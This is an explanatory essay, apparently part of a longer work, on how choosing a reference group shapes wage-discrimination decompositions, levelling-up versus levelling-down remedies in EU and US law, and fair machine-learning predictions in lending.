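In 1973, Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a method for splitting the gap in average pay between two groups into an explained and an unexplained part. The explained part is the gap that would remain if one pay formula applied to everyone, so it comes only from differences in characteristics such as experience. The unexplained part comes from the difference between the two groups' current pay formulas.

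Let $\bar{X}_m$ and $\bar{X}_f$ be men's and women's average characteristics, and let $\beta_m$ and $\beta_f$ be what employers pay men and women for each unit of them. The analyst estimates the two β's with separate regressions for men and women. With men's formula as the reference, the gap in average pay is

$$\bar{Y}_m-\bar{Y}_f = (\bar{X}_m-\bar{X}_f)\,\beta_m + \bar{X}_f\,(\beta_m-\beta_f)$$

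and with women's formula it is

$$\bar{Y}_m-\bar{Y}_f = (\bar{X}_m-\bar{X}_f)\,\beta_f + \bar{X}_m\,(\beta_m-\beta_f)$$

In each line, the first term is the explained part and the second is the unexplained part. The total is the same in every line, but the parts usually differ. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, calls this the index number problem. The name comes from price statistics, where measured inflation depends on whether the statistician prices the first year's basket of goods or the second year's.

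In the earlier pay example, men earn 20 plus 3 per year of experience and average 10 years, while women earn 20 plus 2 per year and average 6 years. The average pay gap is 18. Valued at the men's rate, the 4-year difference in experience explains 4 × 3 = 12 of the gap and leaves 6 × 1 = 6 unexplained. Valued at the women's rate, it explains 4 × 2 = 8 and leaves 10 × 1 = 10 unexplained.

The two versions differ on only 4 of the 18. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) also describes a split into three parts. In this example they are 8 for women's shorter experience, 6 for their lower rate, and 4 for the two in combination. The 4 is treated as explained under the male reference and unexplained under the female reference.

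Under any reference, the unexplained part can be a poor measure of discrimination. It includes the effect of every relevant characteristic the analyst failed to record. It can also be too small if the analyst adjusts for occupation. Oaxaca (2007), in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, points out that this adjustment treats women's occupations as their own choice, although discrimination may have kept them out of others. The pay example avoids both problems by assuming that experience is the only thing that ought to affect pay.

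### Averages of the two groups' rates

Using men's rates as the reference implies that employers pay men correctly and underpay women, while using women's rates implies that they pay women correctly and overpay men. Cotton (1988), in *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials*, rejects the equivalent claims about race, arguing that underpaying Black workers subsidises overpaying white workers, so both groups' pay would change without discrimination. If white workers' pay would stay the same, they would have no economic reason to object to ending discrimination, and if Black workers' pay would stay the same, they would have no economic reason to want it to end.

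Suppose that without discrimination the employer would pay everyone 20 plus b for each year of experience. Men are then overpaid by an average of 10(3 − b) and women underpaid by an average of 6(b − 2), and these amounts add up to the unexplained part. In 1983 the economist Cordelia Reimers proposed setting b to the simple average of the two groups' rates. Cotton weights the rates by each group's share of workers, and the table assumes that 70% of workers are men.

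| Reference | Pay per year of experience | Explained | Overpayment of men | Underpayment of women | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's rates | 3 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Women's rates | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reimers | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Cotton | 2.7 | 10.8 | 3 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

Cotton compared the references using 1980 census data on 21,341 white men and 2,785 Black men, who earned an average of $7.48 and $6.04 an hour, respectively. Unequal treatment accounted for 48.5% of the wage gap with white men's rates as the reference and 95.4% with Black men's rates. It accounted for 50.9% with Cotton's own reference, which gives white men's rates a weight of about 0.9 to reflect their share of employed men.

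Cotton divides this 50.9% into 22.5% for the overpayment of white men and 28.4% for the underpayment of Black men, but these figures don't follow from the weights. With a weight of 0.9 on white men's rates, the overpayment should be a tenth of 95.4%, or 9.5%, and the underpayment nine-tenths of 48.5%, or 43.7%. The total rises only slightly, to 53.2%, but the average Black man's loss becomes more than four times the average white man's gain.

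Cotton also assumes that ending discrimination would redistribute pay without changing the total wage bill, but weighting by shares of workers doesn't guarantee this. In the pay example, Cotton's reference lowers men's pay by 3 on average and raises women's by 4.2. Because 70% of workers are men, average pay falls by 0.84. To keep the wage bill the same, the weight on men's rate has to be 0.8, because men have 80% of the total years of experience. The employer would then pay about 2.8 per year of experience, and 6.8 of the gap would be unexplained. Premiums based on the insurer's population weights fell short of claims for the same reason.

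### Deriving the reference from employers' preferences

An average is a plausible guess, but a reference derived from a theory of why employers discriminate would be better. The usual starting point is Gary Becker's theory, in which some employers will give up profit to avoid employing members of a group. Oaxaca gives the example of an employer who treats a woman's wage as 15% higher than it is. If men earn $20 an hour, this employer will hire an equally productive woman only at $17.39 or less, since 17.39 × 1.15 = 20.

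Neumark (1988), in *Employers' Discriminatory Behavior and the Estimation of Wage Discrimination*, showed that different preferences imply different references. Suppose men and women with the same skills are equally productive, and one more worker of either sex adds v to the employer's revenue. Let $t_m$ and $t_f$ be the amounts, positive or negative, that the employer would pay just to have one more man or one more woman on the staff. The employer hires until

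$$w_m = v + t_m \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_f = v + t_f$$

where $w_m$ and $w_f$ are men's and women's wages. An employer without such preferences would pay everyone v, so v is the wage without discrimination. The next table shows what it would be if men earned $20, women earned $17.39 and 70% of workers were men.

| Employer's preference | Implication | Wage without discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes employing women, neutral about men | $t_m = 0$, so $v = w_m$ | $20.00 |
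| Likes employing men, neutral about women | $t_f = 0$, so $v = w_f$ | $17.39 |
| Cares only about the proportion of men to women | $v$ is the average wage | $19.22 |

In the third case, hiring more men and women in the existing proportion affects the employer only through profit. With M men and F women, this means that $Mt_m + Ft_f = 0$. Adding M times the first wage equation to F times the second then gives $v = (Mw_m + Fw_f)/(M+F)$. Neumark makes this assumption separately for each type of labour, such as skilled and unskilled, so the weights depend on the mix of men and women in each type.

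The derivation shows what someone has to believe about employers to defend each reference. It doesn't show which belief is true, and pay records can't either, because the same two wages are consistent with all three employer preferences.

Other evidence so far doesn't all favour the same reference. *A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market* (Salamanca, 2016) presents a model in which competition eventually drives out firms that dislike a group but not firms that favour one. If real markets work like this model, the discrimination that survives in competitive industries is favouritism, and the disfavoured group's wages are the right reference. *A test of the measures of non-discriminatory wages* (1992) compares candidate references using estimates of how wage discrimination affects employment. Measures that reflect the numbers of majority and minority workers appeared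 to do better than either group's own wages.

### Fitting one formula to everyone

Oaxaca and Ransom (1994), in *On Discrimination and the Decomposition of Wage Differentials*, put four methods into a single general form. The reference is

$$\beta^* = \Omega\,\beta_m + (I-\Omega)\,\beta_f$$

where Ω is a matrix of weights and I is the identity matrix. Setting Ω to I gives men's rates, setting it to 0 gives women's, and ½I gives Reimers's average. Oaxaca jokes in the 2009 lecture notes that this narrows the possibilities "to an infinite number". The lecture notes suggest

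$$\Omega = (X'X)^{-1}X_m'X_m$$

where $X_m$ holds the men's records and X holds everyone's. This choice gives the same reference as one regression fitted to all workers without recording their sex, which is also the estimate that Neumark recommends for the third kind of employer.

Because the weights form a matrix, the resulting rate doesn't have to lie between the two groups' rates. In the pay example, suppose 70% of workers are men and experience has a standard deviation of 4 years within each sex. The pooled formula is then 18.1 + 3.01M, where M is years of experience. Each year of experience adds more pay under this formula than either sex gets now, and the unexplained part of the gap is just under 6, slightly less than under men's own rates.

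#### The objection to pooling

The economist Nicole Fortin objected that this regression is biased because it leaves out sex. Jann shows the effect in a model where education raises everyone's pay by the same rate γ, and being a woman changes pay by a fixed amount δ. The pooled rate is

$$\gamma^* = \gamma + \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,F)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where Z is education and F is 1 for women and 0 for men. If discrimination lowers women's pay and women have less education, δ and the covariance are both negative, so the pooled rate is too high. As Jann puts it, the analyst ends up explaining the pay gap between men and women by sex.

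This is why leaving out sex raised the rate per year from 3 to 3.3 in the earlier example, where women earned 6 less than men at every level of experience. *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions* (Elder, Goddeeris and Haider, 2010) shows that pooling systematically overstates how much of a gap the recorded characteristics explain.

Jann recommends always including a group indicator in the pooled regression. Elder and colleagues find its coefficient an attractive single measure of the unexplained gap. In the original pay example, including the indicator gives a common rate of 2.7 per year and an unexplained gap of 7.2. Cotton's method gives the same figures, but only because experience varies as much among men as among women.

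The choice of reference group can determine whether an analyst finds an unexplained gap. In *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010) analyse American survey data from 2000 in which men's average log wage was 0.233 higher than women's, a gap of about 26%. At men's rates, 0.036 of the 0.233 is unexplained, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the rates from a regression on both sexes that includes a group indicator, the unexplained part is 0.092, which is clearly above zero.

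#### The case for pooling

Someone who accepts Neumark's third assumption can defend the steepness of the pooled rate as a correct forecast of what employers would pay. In the example with a fixed penalty of 6 for women, the average wage is 0.6 below men's pay at a level of experience where 90% of workers are men, and 5.4 below at a level where 10% are. If men have more experience, paying everyone at each level the average wage for that level would make pay rise faster with experience.

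The reply is coherent, but its forecast is only as reliable as its assumption about employers. Another objection is that women at the mostly male level would gain 5.4, while women at the mostly female level would gain only 0.6, because few men there could have their pay reduced to fund an increase. Someone who thinks discrimination cost all the women 6 will not regard the second group as compensated.

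Fortin and colleagues note that using the group indicator assumes a single constant is enough to remove the effect of group membership from the pay formula. This assumption fails in the original pay example, where sex affects the rate per year.

The indicator's coefficient, 7.2, is also a weighted average. The pay difference between the sexes is 10 at men's average experience and 6 at women's, and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. The difference at men's average experience gets a weight of only 0.3, even though men are 70% of workers. The economist Słoczyński developed a version of the decomposition that instead measures the "average outcome gap", which in this example is the average difference over all workers, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8.

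### When ending discrimination changes everyone's pay

All of these references use current wages, which people earn under discrimination. Fortin and colleagues warn that this can fail for economy-wide changes, and give unions as an example. Non-union workers' wages don't show what everyone would earn if unions disappeared, because unions affect non-union wages too. Similarly, a pay structure without discrimination might differ from both men's and women's current pay. In the 2009 lecture notes, Oaxaca assumes only that this pay structure would depend on the two current ones in the "immediate aftermath" of discrimination ending.

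Ending discrimination might change wages partly by changing who works. In *Estimating the employment effects of wage discrimination*, Baldwin and Johnson estimated from 1984 data that wage discrimination had reduced American women's employment by a net four million jobs. If those women returned to work, the larger supply of labour could lower some wages. But Baldwin and Johnson also take their result as support for Becker's view that discriminating employers use labour inefficiently, so ending discrimination could raise output and pay. Even Neumark's v could change, because it is what one more worker adds at current levels of employment.

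Workers' characteristics would change as well. Cotton expects differences in skills to shrink in the long run, as Black workers compete on equal terms. In the pay example, better pay might lead women to stay in work longer. If their average experience rose from 6 to 8 years, the gap at men's rates would fall from 12 to 6.

Without discrimination, wages could rise for both groups. Suppose better use of women's skills raised everyone's pay to 20 plus 3.2 per year of experience. Women with 6 years of experience would gain 7.2, and men with 10 years would gain 2. The unexplained part of the wage gap counts the men's gain as a negative overpayment, so it would be 7.2 − 2 = 5.2. This is less than the 6 obtained using men's current rates as the reference, even though women would be losing 7.2 to discrimination. The unexplained gap therefore measures how unequally discrimination affects the two groups,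 and it can understate the harm to the group treated worse.

Employers' power over wages is another reason to look outside the range of current pay. An employer with few competitors can pay workers less than they add to revenue, and can pay least to those who are least likely to leave. Oaxaca describes a study of an American company that had lost a lawsuit over sex discrimination. Wages affected women's decisions to leave the company less than men's, and the pay gap predicted from this difference was very close to the gap estimated by the usual method. Under this theory, both sexes earn less than they would in a competitive market. "Without discrimination" could therefore mean that the employer loses its power over wages, which would raise men's pay too, or only that it can't use that power to pay women less than men, which might not.

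### Fair worlds built from current pay

Methods such as fairadapt and warping build a fair world by giving one group the other's current distribution. With men as the reference, a woman with 6 years of experience gets a salary of 38 instead of 32. This is a reasonable estimate of what she would earn if her employer paid her as it now pays men, because changing one person's salary has almost no effect on anyone else's. Adjusting every woman's salary this way gives the wages of an economy without discrimination only if ending discrimination would leave men's pay unchanged.

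The assumption that one group's earnings formula would stay the same if it were applied to another group is more plausible when the other group is small. Cotton quotes the economist Stanley Masters, who argued that paying Black workers by the white earnings formula would be unlikely to change that formula, because Black workers were a small percentage of the population. This is a better argument for using the larger group as the reference than the statistical arguments about estimation error or changing the data as little as possible. But it is weak when comparing men and women, because women are a large part of the workforce.

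Estimates of wages without discrimination should use each group's share of the labour market, not its share of a lender's applicants. A bank branch where 90% of applicants are men has the same reason to expect men's wages to change as a branch with equal numbers of men and women. Both branches should therefore use the same estimate of what a woman would earn without discrimination, even though the weights on men's and women's scores in their most accurate fair predictions would differ between the branches.

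A lender that isn't sure how wages would change without discrimination can still choose to assess women as if they were paid like men, but it shouldn't describe the resulting incomes as what women would have earned. It can also check whether the uncertainty affects its decisions. If it makes a fixed number of loans, changing every applicant's income by the same amount wouldn't change who gets one, but changing how much pay rises with experience might.

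## Legal and ethical arguments for one group's treatment

A lender or employer that can't work out what would happen without discrimination can still level up, which means giving everyone the treatment that the better-off group gets now. Levelling down gives everyone the worse-off group's treatment, which is just as equal. Courts have had to choose between the two in disputes over pensions, pay and holidays, and the EU's highest court has sometimes called the favoured group's rules the only valid standard.

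### EU law before and after new rules

Until 1991, women in the pension scheme of Avdel Systems, a British company, could retire at 60 and men at 65. In May 1990, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Barber*, a case about another scheme, that such a difference was unlawful. Avdel then raised women's pension age to 65. Women who still retired at 60 now lost up to 20% of their pension, and women brought 78 claims. In *Smith and Others v Avdel Systems Limited* (1994), the Court ruled differently for each of three periods.

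| Period of service | What EU law required |
|---|---|
| Before 17 May 1990, the date of *Barber* | Nothing, so it gave no reason to cut women's pensions |
| 17 May 1990 to 30 June 1991 | Men get women's pension age of 60 |
| From 1 July 1991, when Avdel's new rule began | Any common age, including 65 |

In the middle period the scheme had not yet adopted an equal rule, so the only proper way to comply was to give men what women had. The Court accepted the equal rule that applied from July 1991 because the treaty requires equal pay "without imposing any specific level of pay". The scheme couldn't soften the change for women by phasing it in, since that would have prolonged the discrimination.

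Later cases follow the same pattern. Petya Milkova, a Bulgarian civil servant with a mental illness, lost her job when her agency cut its posts from 105 to 65. If she had been an ordinary employee, the agency would have needed the labour inspectorate's permission to dismiss her. In *Milkova* (2017), the CJEU left it to the Bulgarian court to decide whether this difference was justified. If it was not, the rules for employees were "the only valid point of reference", and civil servants had to get the same protection. The Court privileges this reference only until a country adopts new rules that restore equal treatment.

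That time can be short. Austria used to give a paid holiday on Good Friday only to members of certain minority churches. Markus Achatzi, who was not a member, sued his employer for €109.09 in holiday pay. The CJEU's *Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019) held that until Austria changed its law, employers had to give the day off to other workers who asked in advance, or pay them extra if the employer refused. As McCrea (2019) explains in *You're all individuals!*, the Austrian parliament could still either keep the holiday for everyone or abolish it. It abolished the holiday less than four weeks later, before the next Good Friday. According to Eichmeyer and Andréewitch (2019), in *No additional public holiday pay for working on Good Friday*, employees instead gained the right to choose when to take one day of their existing leave.

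The size of the favoured group made no difference to the remedy. A Dutch commentator on the case guessed that no more than 4% of Austrians belonged to the favoured churches. If so, an average weighted by group size would have given every worker at most €4.36.

#### Why the favoured group's rules apply in the meantime

One explanation for the EU rule is that a court dealing with unequal rules has few other options. The favoured group already has a legal right to its treatment, and removing it for past years would upset plans people had made. The British supermarket chain Safeway told its staff in 1991 that the pension age would be 65 for both sexes, but didn't formally amend the scheme until 1996. More than £100 million depended on whether men could claim a pension age of 60 for the years in between. Tanchev (2019), an advisory opinion to the Court in *Safeway Ltd v Andrew Richard Newton*,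 argued that levelling up is obligatory until a legally enforceable new rule takes effect, and that levelling down is optional from then on. The Court then ruled against backdating. According to Shoosmiths' *Safeway v Newton CJEU rules retrospective levelling down is not permitted*, a scheme can generally level down only from the date of the amendment.

A bank that designs a new scoring system is in Avdel's position after July 1991, because it is writing the new rule itself. By analogy with these cases, it could use either sex's treatment. A court hearing women's complaints about the old system would have more reason to insist on the treatment men received.

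#### Who counts as favoured

The Court adds that its approach applies "only if there is a valid point of reference". It found none in *Specht* (2014), where German civil servants' starting pay had depended on their age. The Court could not identify one favoured category whose pay everyone else should get.

Predictions can have the same problem. In the earlier example where both sexes averaged 60, women did better below the median and men did better above it, so neither sex is the favoured group overall. A court or bank could still compare their treatment at each rank.

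A rule can also favour a group that is worse off overall. Spain paid a pension supplement only to mothers of two or more children. According to the newspaper Ara, the government wanted to reduce the gap between men's and women's pensions. Agence Europe's *Invalidity pensions in Spain* recounts that the CJEU ruled in 2019 that excluding fathers was unlawful, and in 2023 clarified what Spain owed them. Fathers were the disadvantaged group under this rule, and the CJEU said they must get the same arrangements as mothers. Extending the supplement to fathers therefore gave money to the sex that already had the larger pensions. The principle "use the better-off group's treatment" gives different answers depending on whether "better off" refers to this supplement or to pensions as a whole.

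### US law allows both directions

The US Equal Pay Act of 1963 gives levelling up more lasting protection. It requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work in the same establishment, and forbids employers to comply by reducing anyone's wage rate. The employer in the earlier pay example would have to raise women's rate to men's. If women had the higher rate, the employer would have to raise men's rate instead, so the Act does not make men the standard.

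The US Constitution sets no such floor. *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) concerned a rule that reduced some retired people's Social Security benefits but temporarily exempted most of the women affected. Congress had provided that if a court struck down the exemption, nobody would get it. The government argued that Robert Mathews, a retired man, could therefore gain nothing by suing. The Supreme Court let him sue because a court can remedy unequal treatment by withdrawing a benefit as well as by extending it. The Court then upheld the exemption, which protected people who had planned their retirement around the old rules.

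In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Court levelled down. An unmarried American mother could pass on citizenship to a child born abroad if she had lived in the United States for one year. An unmarried father needed ten years, including five after the age of 14, and Luis Morales-Santana's father had fallen 20 days short of those five. The Court agreed that the difference was unconstitutional, but it applied the longer requirement, by then reduced to five years, to unmarried mothers in future, which left Morales-Santana without citizenship.

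The Court said that extending the benefit was usually the right remedy, but it removed the one-year rule because it believed Congress would have preferred that. The longer requirement was the general one, and also applied to married couples in which only one parent was American. The Austrian holiday was also a favourable exception for a small group, but the European court extended it until the legislature acted.

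#### Pay, pensions and predictions

Legislators and judges did not write any of these rules for prediction targets. A court can equalise a pension age or wage by order because it is something a person receives. A credit score estimates whether a person will repay, so raising the woman's score from 58 to 68 may get her a loan but doesn't change her chance of repaying.

Since 1991, American law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. If this ban applies to a hiring model's scores, it could prevent an employer from mapping women's scores to men's distribution. It would equally prevent the reverse, so it doesn't favour any reference group.

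### The objection to levelling down

Moral philosophers have a more general argument against using the worse-off group's treatment. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit pointed out that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody, because it would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people. He called this the levelling-down objection. Many people conclude that helping the worse off is what matters, and that equality is valuable mainly as a way of doing so.

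At the bank, the objection applies directly to the female reference, which costs 350 men their loans without helping any woman.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that much of the field levels down by default. Researchers often measure fairness by the gap between groups, and a model can close a gap by performing worse for the group it served better. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. The model could make the rates equal by missing another 20% of the first group's cancers, but some of those patients would die and no one in the second group would benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that the model must reach for every group, which directs effort towards the group with poor results.

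This is a good objection to using parity as the only goal. It applies only partly to choosing a reference group, because a higher predicted score may not benefit a person the way detecting a cancer benefits a patient. Even in medicine, levelling up one measure can worsen another. A hospital can detect more cancers by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but more healthy patients will have biopsies.

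#### When the favoured treatment is a mistake

Strict egalitarians can agree that blinding people, as in Parfit's example, is wrong and still defend some levelling down. They can say that equality is one value among several, and that the others outweigh it in this case. Levelling down may also have benefits, such as ending a privilege that marks one group as superior.

But equal treatment can be an insult. In 1971, the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to keep its public swimming pools closed after the city had shut them rather than desegregate them. Black and white residents lost the same pools, but few people would say the city's decision advanced equality.

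A better reason for levelling down is that the favoured group should never have been treated so favourably. If tax inspectors overlook fraud by men, the remedy is to investigate men, not to overlook fraud by women too. If loan officers overrate men by 10 points, using men as the reference group overrates women as well. Levelling up therefore requires some reason to think the favoured treatment is acceptable.

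#### How far up?

The levelling-down objection also doesn't explain why the bank should stop at men's scores. The rule 60 + 40u is counterfactually fair too, and gives everyone a higher score than the male reference does. If higher scores are always better, the bank should approve every applicant.

A defender of levelling up can answer by adding a second condition. Suppose the fair target g(u) must leave nobody with a lower score than now, and must raise scores no further than that requires. It then has to be at least as high as both groups' scores at each rank, so the lowest possible target is

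$$g(u)=\max\left(q_{\text{male}}(u),\,q_{\text{female}}(u)\right)$$

At the bank, men score higher at every rank, so this is the same as using men as the reference group. The two conditions justify that choice without mentioning men.

When the groups' scores cross, the same conditions produce a reference that matches neither group's scores. In the example where men score 40 + 40u and women 50 + 20u, applicants below the median get women's scores and those above it get men's. The average score rises from 60 to 62.5, although men and women already had the same average.

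This rule is clear and reasonable for benefits that an organisation can afford to extend. Its weakness is the condition that nobody may lose, which covers only applicants and treats their present scores as entitlements. The bank's owners, depositors or other customers may have to pay for the higher scores. Men who currently get loans because officers overrate them also keep those loans.

### Choosing the reference for the least advantaged

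Tang and colleagues, whose criticism of constrained models came up earlier, choose references by how much they help the people who are worst off. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are arranged to benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible. Tang and colleagues apply it to the model that produces a prediction, in the following steps:

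1. Fit a model for each variable from its direct causes, without any fairness constraint.
2. List the objectionable links, such as the one from sex to income.
3. Give each of those links a fixed input, called a reference point, which is the same for everyone. The other links use people's recorded values, or values recomputed from earlier corrections.
4. Choose the set of reference points that gives the least advantaged group the highest average prediction.

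If r is a choice of reference points and Ŷ_r is the resulting prediction, the last step is

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_r\;E\left[\hat Y_r\mid \text{least advantaged}\right]$$

When there are many links, Tang and colleagues can't try every combination, so they use simulated annealing, which makes random changes and is less likely to accept changes that worsen the result as the search goes on. They don't have to refit the model for each combination.

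In the pay example, the only unfair link is from sex to pay. Women average 38 at men's rates and 32 at women's, so under the rule the employer uses men's rates. The rule also prevents the employer from raising scores without limit, because the reference point must be one of the variable's possible values, so the employer can treat everyone as male or female but not as A = −2.

#### The results on income data

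Tang and colleagues tested the rule on the Adult data, with women as the least advantaged group. They counted a predicted income of more than $50,000 as an approval. The table shows how approval rates changed, in percentage points, as the researchers added links to the objectionable list. It separates people by their actual income.

| Objectionable links | Best reference points | Women, up to $50,000 | Women, over $50,000 | Men, up to $50,000 | Men, over $50,000 |
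|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex to income | Male | +0.6 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Also marital status to income | Female, married | +38.7 | +44.9 | +32.3 | +26.9 |
| Also marital status to employment | Female, married, married | +39.1 | +44.2 | +32.8 | +27.1 |
| Also marital status to education | Male, married, married, single | +48.3 | +42.6 | +46.3 | +29.8 |

With only the link from sex to income on the list, treating everyone as male was best for women. When Tang and colleagues added the link from marital status to income, women's predictions were highest on average when the model treated everyone as female on the first link and as married on the second. The better choice for sex therefore depended on how the model treated marital status, an interaction like the one between sex and experience in the pay example.

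Tang and colleagues conclude that helping women does not necessarily mean treating them as men. The result supports this, but most of the increase in women's approval rates came from marital status. Changing the sex input alone raised approval rates by less than 3 points, while adding marriage raised women's by about 40. The sex reference also switched back to male when the link from marital status to education was added to the links treated as unfair. The best reference for sex therefore depends on decisions about other variables, so anyone who disputes whether the link to education is unfair is also disputing the reference for sex.

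The rule can also give different answers in different places. Tang and colleagues applied it to 2021 census data on public health coverage for people with low incomes in three states. They defined the least advantaged as people with disabilities or difficulties with sight, hearing or cognition. For the link from sex to income, the best reference was male in California and New York but female in Florida. For the link from education to coverage, the best reference was a fifth-grade education in California and New York and a seventh-grade education in Florida.

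The education result is understandable, since public coverage is meant for people in need and the rule selects the reference point that makes coverage most likely. It also shows that the rule doesn't necessarily select the dominant group. The differences between states could reflect different patterns of discrimination, as Tang and colleagues suggest, but some could be noise. If two reference points give nearly the same average, a small change in the data can alter which one the rule selects.

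#### What the rule ignores

Treating everyone as a married woman made the predictions much less accurate. Approval rates rose by 39 percentage points among women who earned $50,000 or less, so the model wrongly predicted a high income for many more of them. About 11% of women and 30% of men in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. Given those shares, the changes in the table imply that overall accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points.

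Tang and colleagues base their reply on Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a result is fair if it comes from a fair procedure, and no independent standard identifies the right outcome. On this view, present incomes can't serve as the test, because the objectionable links helped to produce them. This is a good defence if the prediction decides who gets a benefit, but it doesn't help a lender that needs to know whether a person can repay from their current income.

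The rule also maximises an average, so some members of the least advantaged group can lose. Suppose applicants P and Q from the bank example with two latent ranks are both women. P has a high income and a poor credit history, and Q has the reverse. Women average 60 under the male reference and 50 under the female one, so the rule selects the male reference. P rises from 45 to 69, but Q falls from 59 to 55. If low income is what makes someone badly off, the rule has helped the better-off woman and harmed the worse-off one. The bank could define the least advantaged more narrowly, as Tang and colleagues allow, but it would then make much of the ethical judgement in choosing that definition.

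Rawls designed the difference principle for the main institutions of society and judged people's positions by their lifetime prospects. Applying the principle to one prediction assumes that a higher prediction improves those prospects.

### When a higher prediction doesn't help

A loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it. Suppose again that the bank's recorded scores are correct percentage chances of repayment. With the male reference and a cut-off of 60, the 150 additional women who get loans have real chances of repaying between 50% and 60%, averaging 55%, so about 68 of them will default.

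*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how such loans affect borrowers' later credit scores. In its simulations, repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. With these figures, the 150 women can expect to lose an average of 26 points each. Some men whom the bank already approves at scores just above 60 can also expect to lose points, so the figures are as much an argument against the cut-off as against the reference.

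This objection has good replies in some cases. If loan officers underrate women by 10 points, the women's real chances are between 60% and 70%, and the higher score corrects a mistake. If women default more often because the bank charges them more interest, giving them men's interest rates could raise their repayment rates. But the bank can't sensibly use men's score for a woman while leaving in place whatever makes her less able to repay, so the case for levelling up the prediction is stronger when the bank also levels up the loan terms.

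Sometimes nobody knows whether a higher number helps the patient, as with kidney and lung results. When the number of places or the budget is fixed, levelling up for everyone is impossible, because each extra loan to a woman takes one from somebody else. An employer can add money to pay and pensions, although the sum at stake for Safeway shows that the cost may be large.

Some arguments for the worse-off group still hold when loans are scarce. A bank with 850 loans to give can still ask which applicants would benefit most from one. But it can't claim that nobody loses, which was the appeal of levelling up.

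### Men as the norm

Feminists have objected to the male reference for a different reason, which is that it makes standards suited to men's bodies and careers seem neutral. In *Difference and Dominance*, a lecture published in 1987, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that equality law measures women against men, so a woman can claim equal treatment to the extent that she resembles a man, or special treatment to the extent that she differs from one.

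In the pay example, men's higher rate per year of experience rewards long, uninterrupted careers, which men have more often. Applying that rate to everyone raises women's pay, but it leaves a larger gap between men and women than applying women's rate would, because women have less experience and each year of it counts for more. An employer can therefore treat women exactly as it treats men without considering whether it rewards the right things.

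When sociologists report the effects of race or sex, they usually choose one group as the reference and compare the others with it. In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese (2021) found that the reference group was men or white people in about three-quarters of the recent tables they examined from two leading journals. They argue that this habit subtly presents dominant groups as normal and others as departures from them.

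In an ordinary regression, changing the omitted group changes the coefficients but not the predictions. In methods such as fairadapt, changing the reference group can change everyone's prediction, so a modeller who follows the sociologists' habit is also deciding how to treat people.

The usual reply is that using men as the reference group makes their scores the standard, but not their lives. The European cases support this distinction, since the favoured groups were women, minority churches and employees, and courts extended their rules because those rules were more generous. A bank could similarly describe its reference as "the score without the penalty for being a woman".

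This wording is less insulting than "everyone's score as a man", and it is accurate if the bank has been penalising women. But if the bank has been giving men a bonus, the score without discrimination is everyone's score as a woman. Changing the label answers the worry about what the reference expresses, but the new label is accurate only if men's treatment is the correct one. The change also doesn't answer MacKinnon's deeper objection, because the bank may still be measuring everyone by qualities that men find easier to acquire.

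#### Which man is the comparison?

Discrimination law seems to offer a way to choose the reference group. A case begins with someone who complains of worse treatment, so the court compares that person with a comparator from the group that does better. The comparator is a real or imagined person in a comparable situation.

But the court still has to decide who is comparable. In Achatzi's case, the first Austrian court thought that people outside the favoured churches were not in a comparable situation on Good Friday, and dismissed the claim. The appeal court disagreed, and the CJEU sided with it, partly because church members could spend the day however they liked. The choice of comparator also affected what equality would require. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-193/17 Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019), Austrian employees of other faiths could generally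 take off only the time they needed for religious rites. If the law had used their treatment as the standard for everyone with religious duties, the church members would have had a few hours off instead of a whole day.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) argue in *Mutatis Mutandis* that choosing a comparator is a normative decision, because it expresses a view about what makes people similar and sets a target for the equality that society wants. They give the example of Clara, whose university refused her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. It also refused Mike, who had 12 papers, while Vincent, who had 18, has tenure. Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces women's academic output more than men's.

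If Mike is the comparator, Clara has no case, because the university treats a man with her record the same way. If motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent may be the better comparator, and she has a strong case. Alvarez and Ruggieri call the first kind of comparator *ceteris paribus*, meaning that only the protected attribute changes. They call the second *mutatis mutandis*, meaning that the comparator's other features also change to remove the attribute's effects. They don't claim that either kind is always right.

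Both Mike and Vincent are men, so "treat Clara as the university treats men" is compatible with either decision. The university must first decide whether it should remove the effect of motherhood on publications. If so, it must then choose whether to credit Clara with 18 papers and give her tenure, or judge Vincent as if he had written 12 and take his tenure away. The case for crediting Clara is strong here, provided that the university has posts for both of them and that Vincent's 18 papers are a reasonable standard for tenure.
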